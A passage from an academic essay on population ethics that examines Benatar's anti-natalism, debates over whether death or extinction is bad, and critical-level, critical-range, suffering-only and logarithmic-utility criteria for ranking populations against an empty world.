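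Parfit objected that people in the original position must know that they exist. He thought this biases their choice, just as knowing that we were men would bias our choice of a principle that disadvantages women. Benatar answers that a principle can't disadvantage people who never exist. If this doesn't satisfy us, he sees no reason to exclude merely possible people from the original position, since it is imaginary.

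Michael Bayles argued that maximin has the opposite implication if we are distributing the goods people need in order to get anything else. He reasoned that the non-existent receive none of these goods, so they are the worst off, and we should create as many people as possible. Benatar replies that going without goods is not bad for someone who never exists.

In a review of Benatar's book, the medical ethicist Len Doyal accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that we can use the original position to decide how many people there should be. But he thought rational parties might prefer to exist. Benatar had conceded that a life with nothing bad in it would not be harmful. Doyal asked why it would be irrational to want a life with plenty of good and only a little bad, much less than any actual life contains. He allowed that the parties might accept Benatar's arguments, but did not think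 they would have to.

Benatar (2007), in *Grim news from the original position*, complains that Doyal never discusses maximin, so it is unclear whether Doyal denies that maximin implies an empty population or that the parties would choose it. Benatar also thinks Doyal relies on the common intuition that such lives are worth having, without addressing the arguments against it.

The complaint about maximin is reasonable, but the maximin argument would favour an empty world even if only one life in a trillion were miserable. That is why most philosophers who noticed this implication took it as a reason to reject maximin. Benatar says it makes no difference if the parties can consider probabilities instead, because existing is certain to be bad for them. This is true only if the asymmetry argument, or his pessimism about human lives, is correct. A party who thinks that a million units of pleasure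 count in favour of existing would be happy to become the Lucky Child. So without maximin, the original position gives no independent support for an empty world.

### The last people

Benatar separates the question of whether an empty world would be better from the question of how it might come about. He distinguishes *killing-extinction*, in which the members of a species are killed off, from *dying-extinction*, in which they die naturally and nobody replaces them. He favours only dying-extinction, because killing people cuts their lives short and is usually wrong.

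Dying-extinction would still be hard on the last generation. Their hopes for the future would not be fulfilled, and society would gradually break down. Benatar isn't sure they would suffer more than many people in every generation already do, but he grants it for the sake of argument. He replies that some generation has to be last, so delaying extinction doesn't remove this burden and adds the harm done to all the generations in between.

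However, the burden could fall on fewer people. Benatar compares stopping procreation immediately with continuing for a while at about 75% of the replacement rate. The new people would suffer the harm of existing, but they would make life less bad for those already here. If only the total amount of harm matters, we may create them whenever doing so reduces that total. If people have a right not to be brought into existence, we may create them only to prevent much greater harm, or not at all. Benatar leaves open which view is correct, and says it is unclear whether creating more people would meet either condition.

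Simple arithmetic suggests that a slow decline would not reduce total harm. If each generation is three-quarters as large as the one before, the later generations together contain three times as many people as the present one (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3). Suppose existing harms each of them by *h*. Phasing out humanity then reduces total harm only if stopping immediately would cause people alive today more than 3*h* of extra harm each on average, which is three lifetimes' worth. If each generation is half as large as the one before, the threshold falls to *h*, but there are then only half as many young people to look after the old.

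Averages like these also don't show who would suffer. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the final people as a single block, although their access to the essentials of life would vary widely. This objection doesn't refute the claim that an empty world would be better, but it matters a great deal for any plan to bring one about.

### Whether it would be better to stop existing

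If never existing is better because there is no pain and nobody to miss the pleasure, the same might seem true of being dead. In *Better No Longer to Be*, McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012) argue that Benatar's position implies *pro-mortalism*, the view that suicide is always, or almost always, preferable to living on. They disagree with each other about whether his case for anti-natalism succeeds, and ask only what follows if it does.

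Benatar answers that death, unlike never existing, deprives somebody of pleasure. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett counter with the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. Benatar had objected that this is very hard to believe, since it implies that murder does not harm the victim. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett find this objection strange, because Benatar insists that we can't refute his own view just by calling it counterintuitive.

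Benatar replies that his view would then lead to pro-mortalism only when combined with the Epicurean one, so it doesn't imply pro-mortalism by itself. He seems to be right. He adds that if death really were harmless, pro-mortalism would no longer be alarming. Also, if death can't deprive us of anything because we are no longer there, as the Epicurean argument holds, it is hard to see how it could spare us anything either.

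McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett also compare existing with smoking. They argue that we tell people not to start smoking because smoking itself is harmful, so someone who thinks we shouldn't start lives must think that living is harmful too. Benatar answers that coming into existence may be a serious harm because of terrible things that have already happened or will happen decades from now, and that life may still be worth continuing today despite them.

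Their remaining argument is that if we are as deluded about our lives as Benatar thinks, our interest in staying alive is mostly irrational. Benatar replies that people can overestimate how good their lives are even when those lives are worth continuing. He also thinks an irrational fear of death can still matter, as a fear of heights matters when someone decides whether to take the cableway up Table Mountain.

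Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, grants that death can deprive us of good things, so his argument doesn't rely on Epicurus. He argues that whether death is bad for someone depends on the rest of their life as a whole. Death is bad for them if that remainder would be worth +100 units, and good for them if it would be worth −100. Since Benatar thinks even the best lives are very poor, Leak infers that death would be good for most people, if not everyone. Benatar accepts that optimism can improve a life, so a cheerful outlook worth 30 units might raise someone from −20 to +10. Leak doubts that many of us are close enough to zero for optimism to make the total positive.

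Benatar has also suggested that death is bad because it *annihilates* a person, apart from anything it takes away. Leak tests this with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Limbo Man can live normally, or spend part of his life in a coma and wake up later to enjoy the rest of it. He prefers the coma even though it only delays his death, which suggests that he wants to avoid something other than losing good things. Leak regards this as a mere preference. He adds that it would be sensible for Limbo Man to skip the coma and die sooner if that gave him slightly more good things. So even if annihilation is bad, it seems to matter less than how good the rest of one's life will be. Leak is discussing how good or bad death is for the person who dies, not what anyone should do.

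His argument depends on Benatar's pessimism rather than on the asymmetry. If the Lucky Child died halfway through his life, he would lose about half a million units of pleasure and avoid only about 50 units of pain, so his death would be terrible for him even if he should never have existed. Leak replies that Benatar calls the asymmetry insufficient for anti-natalism. But Benatar meant only that it doesn't show how *great* the harm of existing is, and the claim that never existing is better doesn't imply that death is good.

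Even the pessimism may not be enough to establish Leak's conclusion. Benatar judges lives against perfection and compares this to marking an essay out of 100, where the pass mark is a separate question. A life could therefore be "very poor" by his standard while its remaining years are still worth having. Leak would need to show that they usually are not. Benatar accepts that suicide is rational more often than most people think, but not that it is preferable for most people most of the time.

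### Reasons that depend on desire

Christopher Belshaw argues for anti-natalism without relying on Benatar's distinction between starting a life and continuing one. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), McMahan explains and criticises the argument of Belshaw's "Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry" (2024).

Belshaw begins with a baby whose life would be so bad that we would have a reason to end it immediately. Surely we also had a reason not to create that baby. By the same reasoning, if we have a reason to save a baby who will be happy, we also had a reason to create it, which the procreation asymmetry denies. Belshaw's solution is that death is bad only for those who want to go on living, and babies can't yet want this. On this view, we have no reason, for a baby's own sake, to save its life or to have created it.

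Belshaw thinks suffering is different because it gives us a reason to prevent it whether or not the sufferer has any wishes about the future. A baby will suffer sometimes, and on his view its future pleasures can't compensate for this, because it doesn't yet desire them. He concludes that it is wrong to start even a life that will be worth living. He accepts that, if we consider only the baby, we also have a reason to end its life, though he thinks the interests of parents and others can override this.

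McMahan objects that Belshaw never explains why suffering should always give us reasons while pleasure does so only if someone desires it. Suppose we could make an infant's life much better when it reaches thirty, without making anyone worse off. McMahan thinks we have a reason to do this, even though the infant has no desires about being thirty. He also thinks an infant can have a weak interest in tomorrow's pleasures, because the same mind will experience them, and that these pleasures can make up for pain the infant feels at around the same time.

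McMahan prefers a weaker asymmetry, in which we have some reason to create people who will be well off but a stronger reason not to create people who will be equally badly off. On this view, having children is generally permissible, and a populated world can be better than an empty one if good lives sufficiently outweigh bad ones.

### Why extinction seems bad

McMahan goes further and considers human extinction the worst outcome that is practically possible. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) examines McMahan's explanation, which uses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that would make everyone alive as well off as possible but prevent anyone from having children afterwards. In Roberts's version, the pill raises each living person's wellbeing from 8 to 10 but prevents the existence of many future people who would each have had 10. McMahan argues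 that if taking the pill makes things worse, this must be because of the people who will never exist.

Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and that existing can benefit someone. But to show that extinction is bad, McMahan also needs to show that missing out on existence counts against an outcome in which one never exists. Roberts proposes instead that a person's loss matters morally only in outcomes where that person exists at some time. A miserable child exists and suffers a loss, so creating the child makes things worse. If we don't create a happy child, that child never exists, so the loss doesn't count.

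This is close to Benatar's claim that absent pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. Unlike Benatar, Roberts thinks existing is better for a happy person than never existing, so creating that person does no harm. In her view, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival if everything else is equal and no other available outcome would be even better for the additional people.

Other things are not equal in Glover's example, because people who refuse the pill are worse off than they could have been. If only the losses of people who exist can count, their loss counts, but any loss to the future people whom the pill would prevent does not. Roberts does not claim that we should take the pill, but her principle removes McMahan's reason for refusing it. Someone could therefore prefer an empty future because it is better for people alive today, without believing that existence would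 have harmed anyone else.

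## When total and critical-level views rank the empty population first

The total view and critical-level views can rank an empty population first without claiming that existence harms anyone, because they score whole populations. The total view's score is V = Σ*u* and a critical-level view's is V = Σ(*u* − α), where *u* is a person's lifetime wellbeing, α is the critical level, and the sum covers everyone who ever lives. An empty population scores V = 0 on both.

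Assigning the empty population a value of zero is natural but not required. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, point out that a criterion for ranking populations need not cover the case in which no one ever lives. To include that case, we have to decide how good a single life must be for a population of one to be exactly as good as an empty one. Setting V = 0 for the empty population puts this level at α, the same level that applies when other people exist. Someone who thought it especially valuable that somebody exist could set it much lower, and the empty population would then rank first less often. The average view is undefined for the empty population, because the average would be zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set empty worlds aside for this reason.

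### The condition for an empty optimum

The empty population ranks first on its own only when every other available population scores below zero. If the highest score among the others is exactly zero, the empty population ties for first. On a critical-level view, *n* people with average utility *µ* have value V = *n*(*µ* − α), so average utility must fall below the critical level α in every other population we could bring about. On the total view, it must fall below zero.

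The total view can rank a population above the empty one even if it includes a miserable life. For example, eleven people at welfare 1 and one at −10 have a total of 1, while the empty population has a total of 0. When we can create each person separately, the empty population is best only if every life we could create is below the critical level α, which is 0 on the total view.

The total view can rank the empty population first if good lives depend on bad ones. Suppose a society of any size needs one miner with a welfare of −10 for every three people with a welfare of 3. Each group of four then has a total welfare of −1, so the total view ranks the empty population first, even though three-quarters of the lives in the society are worth living.

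Giving priority to the badly off makes an empty population more likely to rank first. Blackorby and colleagues allow for criteria that transform utilities before adding them, for example by giving triple weight to anything below zero. Two people at 5 and −2 have a plain total of 3, but a weighted total of 5 − 6 = −1. If these two can only exist together, the weighting makes the empty population best, since its total is 0.

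With a positive critical level α, the empty population can rank first even if everyone in the alternative would have a life worth living. If α is 2, a population of 1,000 people at utility 1 scores 1,000 on the total view but 1,000 × (1 − 2) = −1,000 on the critical-level view. The empty population scores 0, so it ranks first on the critical-level view if these are the only options. But if the same resources could support 100 people at utility 5, they would score 100 × (5 − 2) = 300 and rank above the empty population. A positive critical level therefore favours a small, happy population over a large, mediocre one, and favours an empty one only when even a small population couldn't average more than α.

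### Why the critical level might be positive

Blackorby and colleagues wanted to avoid the *repugnant conclusion*, not to justify an empty world. The repugnant conclusion is that, for any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living, like Parfit's Z, is better.

We can't escape it just by replacing the total view's sum with some other formula. Blackorby and colleagues proved in 2005 that the repugnant conclusion follows from a principle called *Pareto plus*, with a few modest assumptions. According to Pareto plus, it is always an improvement to add someone whose life is worth living, if everyone else stays as well off as before. With some invented numbers, the proof goes like this:

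1. Start with 10 people at 100.
2. Add 1,990 people at 0.5. By Pareto plus, this is an improvement.
3. Share the total of 1,995 equally, which gives each of the 2,000 people 0.9975. Equal shares of the same total are at least as good as unequal ones.
4. Raise everyone to 1. This is an improvement too.

So 2,000 people at 1 are better than 10 people at 100, and the same argument works from any level of bliss down to any level above zero. A critical level of 2 blocks the argument at the second step, because each person added at 0.5 makes the world worse by 1.5.

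Blackorby and colleagues therefore reject Pareto plus. They add that it seems to assume that people who never exist have interests. This is a weaker reason, because they also hold that adding someone whose life is not worth living makes the world worse. If they can hold this without giving interests to people who never exist, a defender of Pareto plus can likewise hold that adding someone with a good life makes the world better. The case for a positive α then depends mainly on how bad we think the repugnant conclusion is, and philosophers disagree about that. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, mentions a 2021 paper in which Zuber and colleagues argued that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should not be the main aim of population ethics.

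A vast population of barely good lives (Z) may be worse than a smaller population of excellent ones (A) and still be better than an empty population. Critical-level views, however, rank Z below A in a way that also ranks it below the empty population as a result.

It is also hard to know how high α should be. In *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism*, Renström and Spataro find that in their economic model the optimal population growth rate is the highest possible under the total view and the lowest possible under the average view. A critical-level view gives a rate in between only if α lies within a certain positive range.

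### The sadistic conclusion

Suppose again that α is 2. Adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 12, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it by 100. On this view, then, it is worse to add a hundred people whose lives are worth living than to add one person whose life is miserable. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this sort of result the *sadistic conclusion*. Blackorby and colleagues compare whole populations, using a critical level of 30. One person at −30 scores −60 and four people at 10 score −80, so the population of one miserable person ranks higher.

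The sadistic conclusion has the same source as the empty optimum. If each good life below α makes the world worse by a fixed amount, then a population of such lives is worse than an empty population, and a large enough population of them is worse than any given amount of misery.

Blackorby and colleagues accept this drawback. They point out that their view ranks populations of the same size in the ordinary way, so one person at 1 is better than one person at −10. The order changes only when we add more people at 1, and their view already implies that adding them is bad. This explains the result, but I doubt the explanation will make it less shocking to anyone who found it so.

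Their other defence is more helpful. If some available population has an average above α, one such population will be best, and it hardly matters how the view ranks the bad options. We can add that if no available population does, none scores higher than the empty one. So a critical-level view implies that we should create the miserable person only if we must add either that person or the hundred others.

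Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, raises the different problem that tiny changes in each life can make an enormous difference. With α at 2, a trillion people at 2.01 score +10 billion, which is far better than an empty world. If each of them gets a hangnail that lowers their utility to 1.99, they score −10 billion, which is far worse than an empty world. The total view has the same sort of jump at zero.

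### Attempts to avoid both conclusions

A parent has a disabled child and can either spend more on that child or have a second one. Blackorby and colleagues use this case, which they take from Parfit, to explain what we would have to give up to avoid both conclusions. The utilities are:

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Total view | Critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the first child | 6 | 5 | – | 11 | 7 |
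| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The two views disagree about which choice is better, but neither requires the parent to know anything about Euclid, who died long ago and is unaffected. The average view does, because its ranking depends on Euclid's lifetime utility. If that was 4, average utility is 5 if the parent helps the first child and 4 if the parent has a second, so helping the first is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second is better.

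Blackorby and colleagues call the requirement that Euclid's wellbeing should not matter *utility independence*, and the stronger requirement that his existence should not matter either *existence independence*. They prove that no criterion can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion if it satisfies utility independence, never counts it as an improvement to add a life not worth living, and meets a few basic conditions. Those conditions are:

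- making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement (*strong Pareto*);
- it does not matter who has which utility;
- small changes in utility do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking of populations of the same size;
- every population has some critical level.

In the same paper, Blackorby and colleagues construct a *restricted* critical-level view that avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions by giving up independence. It sorts populations into three tiers. Those with average utility above α come first, ranked by the usual critical-level score. Next come those with an average between zero and α, ranked by their average, and last come those with an average of zero or less, ranked by their total. No number of barely good lives can reach the top tier, and no miserable population can rank above a happy one. But the ranking again depends on Euclid's utility. With α at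 2, helping the first child is better if Euclid's utility was 10 and worse if it was −14. Blackorby and colleagues would rather accept the sadistic conclusion than this dependence.

The restricted view has an advantage in ranking the empty population that they do not discuss. It assigns −1 to a neutral life and −0.5 to 1,000 people at utility 1. If we also assign −1 to the empty population, making it exactly as good as one neutral life, then the 1,000 people are better than the empty population, even though no number of people at utility 1 would be better than a single person at utility 3. We can therefore avoid the repugnant conclusion without ranking an empty world above a world of modestly good lives, if we are willing to let Euclid make a difference.

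Sakamoto gives up other principles. One of his formulas includes a bonus that depends on the geometric mean of everyone's wellbeing and disappears if anyone is at zero or below. It avoids both conclusions, but it violates the principle that we can always make up for adding a person with zero wellbeing by making everyone else sufficiently better off, so a single such person could ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions. Another formula compares suffering first, and considers happy people only if the suffering is equal. This gives up continuity across populations of different sizes, and one slightly unhappy person outweighs any improvement in the lives of the happy. If we extend this formula to an empty world, which contains no suffering, it ranks that world above every population with even one person below zero.

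Sakamoto considers both formulas unacceptable. He also proves that strengthening the two conclusions slightly brings the conflict back unless we drop another axiom. One way to avoid the conflict is to deny that critical levels exist and always rank a smaller population above a larger one. Extended to zero people, this would rank the empty population first in every case. This doesn't help an anti-natalist, though, because it also ranks one life of agony above two lives of bliss.

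Tarsney and Thomas prove that if a large enough population exists whatever we do, the average view ranks our options as a critical-level view does. The critical level α is the average utility of that background population. They argue that the real background population is large, since it includes past people and animals. If its average utility is 2, adding nobody is better than adding 1,000 people at 1, but if its average is −3, adding people at −1 is an improvement. So the average view can favour adding no more people, even though it doesn't determine whether an empty world is best.

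### Critical ranges

Many people think that adding a person to the world is often neither good nor bad, and that this holds at more than one level of wellbeing. Broome calls this "the intuition of neutrality". Critical-range views accommodate it by replacing the single critical level α with a range of levels.

In Thornley's version, we score each population at every level in the range. One population is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high at every level. If each scores higher than the other at some level, the two are incomparable. Suppose the range is 0 to 4, and compare one person at 5 with three people at 2. At a level of 0, the one-person population scores 5 and the three-person population scores 6. At a level of 4, they score 1 and −6, so the two are incomparable.

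Nobody scores zero at every level, which gives the following results:

| Average utility | Score at level 0 | Score at level 4 | Compared with nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Positive | Zero or positive | Better |
| Between 0 and 4 | Positive | Negative | Incomparable |
| 0 or less | Zero or negative | Negative | Worse |

A thousand people at welfare level 1 are therefore incomparable with the empty population. If these are the only alternatives, both are *unbeaten*, since neither is better than the other, but neither is *best*. For the empty population to be best on this range, every other available population would need an average welfare of zero or less, which is almost the same condition as on the total view.

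Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show in *The structure of critical sets* that comparisons at the ends of the range depend on whether a better population must score *higher* at every level in the range or only at least as high. If it must score higher, people at exactly 4 are incomparable with the empty population, because the two tie at the top of the range. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, they study rankings in which one population has to beat another by a certain margin, which can depend on the difference in size. If α is 2 and the margin is always 10, five people at 1 score −5 and are incomparable with the empty population. A thousand people at 1 score −1,000, so the empty population is better.

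Critical ranges bring back the greedy neutrality that caused trouble for Benatar. Take 1,000 people at 100, a population clearly better than the empty one, and add 48,001 people at 2. At the critical level of 4, the score is 96,000 − 96,002 = −2, so the enlarged population is incomparable with the empty one. Now take 1,000 people at −100, a population clearly worse than the empty one, and add 50,001 people at 2. At the critical level of 0, the score is −100,000 + 100,002 = 2, so this enlarged population is also incomparable with the empty one. With enough mildly good lives, this comparison comes out the same whether the other thousand people have very good or very bad lives. Thornley considers results like this a serious objection. He prefers to explain incomparability by the fact that there is often no precise rate at which good things make up for bad ones.

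Gambles provide another argument against critical ranges. Suppose only two people could exist, and each would have a life at welfare level 2. In one gamble, we toss a coin to decide whether to create both of them or neither. In the other, we toss a coin to decide which one to create. Each person has the same chance of the same life in both gambles, so the gambles are plausibly equally good. If we improve the lives in the first gamble to 2.1, it should become the better one.

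On the range from 0 to 4, however, one person at 2 is incomparable both with two people at 2.1 and with an empty population. The first gamble would then be better although neither of its outcomes is as good as either outcome of the second. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a principle of *Negative Dominance* to reject this possibility, and concludes that adding a person can't make two outcomes incomparable in this way. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) show that the principle, with some standard assumptions about risk, reduces a critical range to a single critical level. A defender of ranges could reply that the first gamble is better because it gives each person better prospects, and that we should not expect comparisons of outcomes two at a time to show this. If the reply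 fails, an empty population must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as each alternative, so it can't be unbeaten without being at least as good as all of them.

### Why no critical level matches Benatar's view

Critical-level views resemble Benatar's in that both can count a life worth living against a world, but Benatar's comparison with never existing ignores how much good the life contains. Suppose a life contains *g* units of good and *b* units of bad, so that its utility is *g* − *b*. A critical-level view counts it against the world only if *g* − *b* is less than α. If there is no limit to how good a life can be, *g* can always be large enough for *g* − *b* to exceed α, so no finite α will count every life with something bad in it against the world. For the Lucky Child's life to count against the world, α would have to be above 999,900, and the life of a slightly luckier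 child could still exceed it.

They also disagree about some lives with nothing bad in them. With α at 2, a life with one unit of good and no bad makes the world worse by 1, whereas Benatar thinks such a life is neither a harm nor a benefit.

If lifetime utility does have a maximum, we can set α equal to it. Every imperfect life then scores below zero, and a perfect life ties with never existing. This is the same as scoring a life by how far it falls short of perfection, which seemed the most promising repair of Benatar's argument. But adding up these scores across people leads to an extreme version of the sadistic conclusion. If a perfect life is worth 20, a hundred nearly perfect lives at 19 score −100 in total, while a single life at −70 scores −90, so adding the single life ranks as better.

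As Brown describes them, Benatar's comparisons of Jemima's lives are not transitive. Ranking populations by number is always transitive, so no formula that gives each population a number can reproduce those comparisons without a repair like this.

### Counting only suffering

Criteria that ignore everything good come closer to Benatar's view. The simplest adds up all the bad in people's lives and counts the total as negative.

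| | Good | Bad | Total view | Critical level of 2 | Only the bad counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Child | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 | 999,898 | −100 |
| Mild life | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wretched life | 2 | 12 | −10 | −12 | −12 |
| Nobody | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, no population can rank above the empty one, because none can contain less than zero suffering. The empty population is the only best one if every other available population contains something bad, even just one headache among a trillion blissful lives.

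Knutsson (2024) argues that philosophers have neglected several views of this kind. Fehige wrote that "nothing can be better than an empty world", though this allows that a world where everyone's preferences are satisfied could be equally good. He compared satisfying all of someone's preferences to filling a barrel to the rim. A single frustration makes a life slightly worse than neutral, just as taking out a glass of water leaves the barrel less than full. Robert Huseby, who thinks what matters is that people have enough, accepts that an empty world is among the best conceivable in terms of welfare. Clark Wolf ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain but allows other principles to break ties, so people with no misery in their lives might still be better than nobody.

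We could also count only the lives that are bad overall, at their negative utility, and give all other lives zero. This criterion avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion and satisfies existence independence. But it violates strong Pareto, because raising a happy person from 1 to 1,000 does not count as an improvement. It is also further from Benatar's view, since it gives the Lucky Child zero. To count his life against the world, we have to count the bad *within* lives that are good overall.

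That is a serious problem if somebody is going to exist anyway. The Lucky Child scores −100 and the wretched life −12, so it would be better to create the wretched person than the Lucky Child. Benatar can at least say that pleasure is good for people who exist, but a criterion that counts only the bad cannot take this into account.

Ajantaival (2022) replies that views on which good can make up for bad have worse implications. One is the *very repugnant conclusion*, that a population of wonderful lives can be worse than one that combines terrible lives with a great many barely good ones. On the total view, ten people at welfare 100 score 1,000, while ten people at −100 and 3,000 people at 1 score 2,000. A critical-level view with the level set at 2 gives the same ranking if the 3,000 people are at 3 instead of 1. Criteria that count only suffering avoid this result.

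Knutsson thinks the central mistake in population ethics is to suppose that some people's happiness can make up for *other* people's misery. Many of us will find this persuasive when we think of the ten people at −100. But it is no reason to count the Lucky Child's 100 units of pain for more than his million units of pleasure, since he has both. To rank the empty population above him, Knutsson needs his more radical claim that positive welfare does not exist.

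## Logarithmic utility when consumption is below one

Economists who calculate utility from consumption often use the formula *u* = ln *c*, where *c* is consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, about 0.69, so an extra dollar matters far more to a poor person than to a rich one. Utility is zero when *c* is 1 and negative when *c* is less than 1.

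If everyone consumes 0.8 units, however many people there are, each life has a utility of ln 0.8 = −0.22, so on the total view *n* people have the value V = *n* ln 0.8. The total is −2.2 for ten people, −223 for a thousand and 0 for nobody, so the empty population is best. If everyone consumed 1.2 units, each person would add 0.18 to the total, and more people would always be better. The best population jumps from zero to infinity when consumption rises from just below one unit to just above it, so we need to know how much consumption one unit represents.

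### Dollars and thousands of dollars

Someone who consumes $500 a year has a consumption of 0.5 if we count in thousands of dollars and 500 if we count in dollars. Their utility is ln 0.5 = −0.69 in the first case and ln 500 = 6.21 in the second, although their life is the same in both. A country that removed three zeros from its currency would likewise lower everyone's calculated utility by 6.91.

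Economists can usually ignore this. Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars adds ln 1,000 = 6.91 to each person's utility, which adds 69.1 to the total for ten people, however they share their consumption. If every option contains the same ten people, every option gains 69.1 and the ranking stays the same. But if the options contain different numbers of people, the larger populations gain more:

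| | Counted in thousands | Counted in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at $500 | −6.9 | 62.1 |
| Five people at $2,000 | 3.5 | 38.0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

When consumption is measured in thousands of dollars, the population of five is best and the population of ten is worse than an empty one. Switching to dollars makes the population of ten best and the empty one worst. Making the unit *k* times smaller adds *n* ln *k* to the value of a population of *n*, so choosing a smaller unit can make a larger population rank best.

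Changing the base of the logarithm, by contrast, cannot affect any ranking, because it multiplies every utility by the same positive number and so leaves zero where it was.

### Dividing by neutral consumption

We can fix this by writing *u* = ln(*c*/ν), where ν is the level of consumption at which a life is exactly neutral. If ν is $250 a year, a person who consumes $500 a year is at twice the neutral level, and their utility is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 whether we measure in dollars, thousands of dollars or cents. If ν is $1,000, they are at half the neutral level and their utility is about −0.69. Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, call ν the *well-being subsistence* level, a term from the economist Partha Dasgupta.

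Since ln(*c*/ν) = ln *c* − ln ν, the remedy subtracts a constant from plain logarithmic utility. Someone who uses plain ln *c* has unintentionally set ν to one unit of consumption. Measuring consumption in thousands of dollars a year therefore assumes that a life on $1,000 a year is neutral, while measuring it in dollars assumes that a life on $1 a year is. These are claims about how good people's lives are, and it would be a strange coincidence if the neutral level were exactly one unit of whatever measure someone chose.

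### Sharing a fixed amount

In the opening example, everyone consumed 0.8 units whatever the size of the population. This is a peculiar assumption, because it means that having fewer people would not leave more for each of them. Suppose instead that a fixed amount of resources, R, has to be shared. Logarithmic utility favours equal shares, so each of *n* people gets R/*n*. If we measure consumption in multiples of the neutral level, so that ν is 1, the total view gives

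V = *n* ln(R/*n*).

To find the best population, we differentiate with respect to *n*, which gives ln(R/*n*) − 1. This is zero when R/*n* = *e*, or about 2.72. The best population is therefore R/*e*, and everyone in it consumes about 2.72 times the neutral level. Each life then has a utility of ln *e* = 1, so the total is also R/*e*. When R is 100, the results are:

| People | Consumption each | Utility each | Total |
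|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 |
| 37 | 2.70 | 0.99 | 36.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.67 | −0.41 | −60.8 |

We can also find the optimum without calculus. With logarithmic utility, losing 1% of your consumption lowers your utility by about 0.01. When a newcomer joins a hundred people, each of them gives up about 1% of their consumption, so together they lose about 1 unit of utility. When a newcomer joins a thousand people, each gives up about 0.1%, and the total loss is again about 1. So adding people is worthwhile only as long as the newcomer's own utility is more than 1.

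The empty population beats 150 people but not 37, so the problem with 150 people is that there are too many of them. Comparing only 150 people with nobody could wrongly suggest that nobody should exist. The empty population is best only if R is less than 1, which means there is not enough to give even one person a neutral life. With an R of 0.8, one person would score −0.22 and two would score −1.83.

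The condition is easier to meet if very small populations can't survive. If a society needed at least 120 people to function, 100 units would give them at most 0.83 each, for a total utility of −21.9. The empty population would then be best, even though the same resources could give 37 people quite good lives if a group that small could survive.

People produce goods as well as consume them. Dasgupta has studied a version of the problem in which output depends on both natural resources and the number of people. Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* questions the standard assumption that each additional person adds less to output than the one before. In a larger population, people can specialise and make more kinds of goods, so output per person may rise at first and fall only when natural resources run short. One person might produce 0.3 units, a thousand people 2 units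 each, and a million people 0.7 units each. Lives would then be below neutral in the populations of one and one million, but not in the population of a thousand. The empty population is best only if consumption per person is below ν at every population size.

The average view behaves differently in these models. Maskin notes that if output always has diminishing returns to population, maximising average utility gives a population of zero, which he calls absurd. This happens because consumption per person keeps rising as the population shrinks. If the population must be a whole number, the average view favours one very rich person, since an empty population has no average utility.

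### Poor people with good lives

The fixed-resource model seems to avoid the repugnant conclusion only because resources are limited, which is why it ranks 37 people with decent lives above 99 with lives barely worth living. A person who consumes 1.01 times the neutral level has a utility of about 0.01, so about 3,700 such people would have a higher total than the 37. Under logarithmic utility, they would need some 3,735 units of resources instead of 100, but the total view still implies that this vast population would be *better*.

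If we restore the neutral level ν to the formula, the best consumption per person is *e*ν and the best population is R/(*e*ν). A lower neutral level therefore makes the best population larger and each person's consumption smaller. With R at 100 and ν at 0.01, the best population is about 3,679 people consuming 0.027 each. Nakano and Nishimura say that as ν approaches zero, the best population becomes infinite and consumption per person falls to zero, which they identify with the repugnant conclusion.

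With logarithmic utility, I think this identification is mistaken, because each of the 3,679 people still has a utility of 1, the same as each of the 37 people when ν is 1. They consume very little, but if ν is that low, they need very little to live well. The result looks repugnant because we imagine ourselves living on 0.027 units and suspect that ν is higher.

### Adding a critical level

On a critical-level view, we subtract α from each person's utility, so the value of *n* people is V = *n*[ln(R/(*n*ν)) − α]. Adding a person still lowers the others' total utility by about 1, so adding people increases V only while each person's utility exceeds 1 + α. The best consumption per person rises to *e*ν*e*^α.

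If ν and α are both 1, the best consumption is about 7.39 units per person. With R at 100, the best population is 14 people, which scores 13.5. The population of 37 that was best on the total view now scores −0.2, slightly below the empty population's 0. But an empty population is best only if R is below 2.72, since one person with more than that would have a utility above the critical level.

Nakano and Nishimura define the *social threshold*, κ, as the consumption at which a life reaches the critical level. With logarithmic utility, κ is ν*e*^α, and subtracting a critical level has the same effect as raising neutral consumption from ν to κ. Two people could therefore agree on every ranking but disagree about whether lives just below κ are bad for those who live them, or good but not good enough to improve the world.

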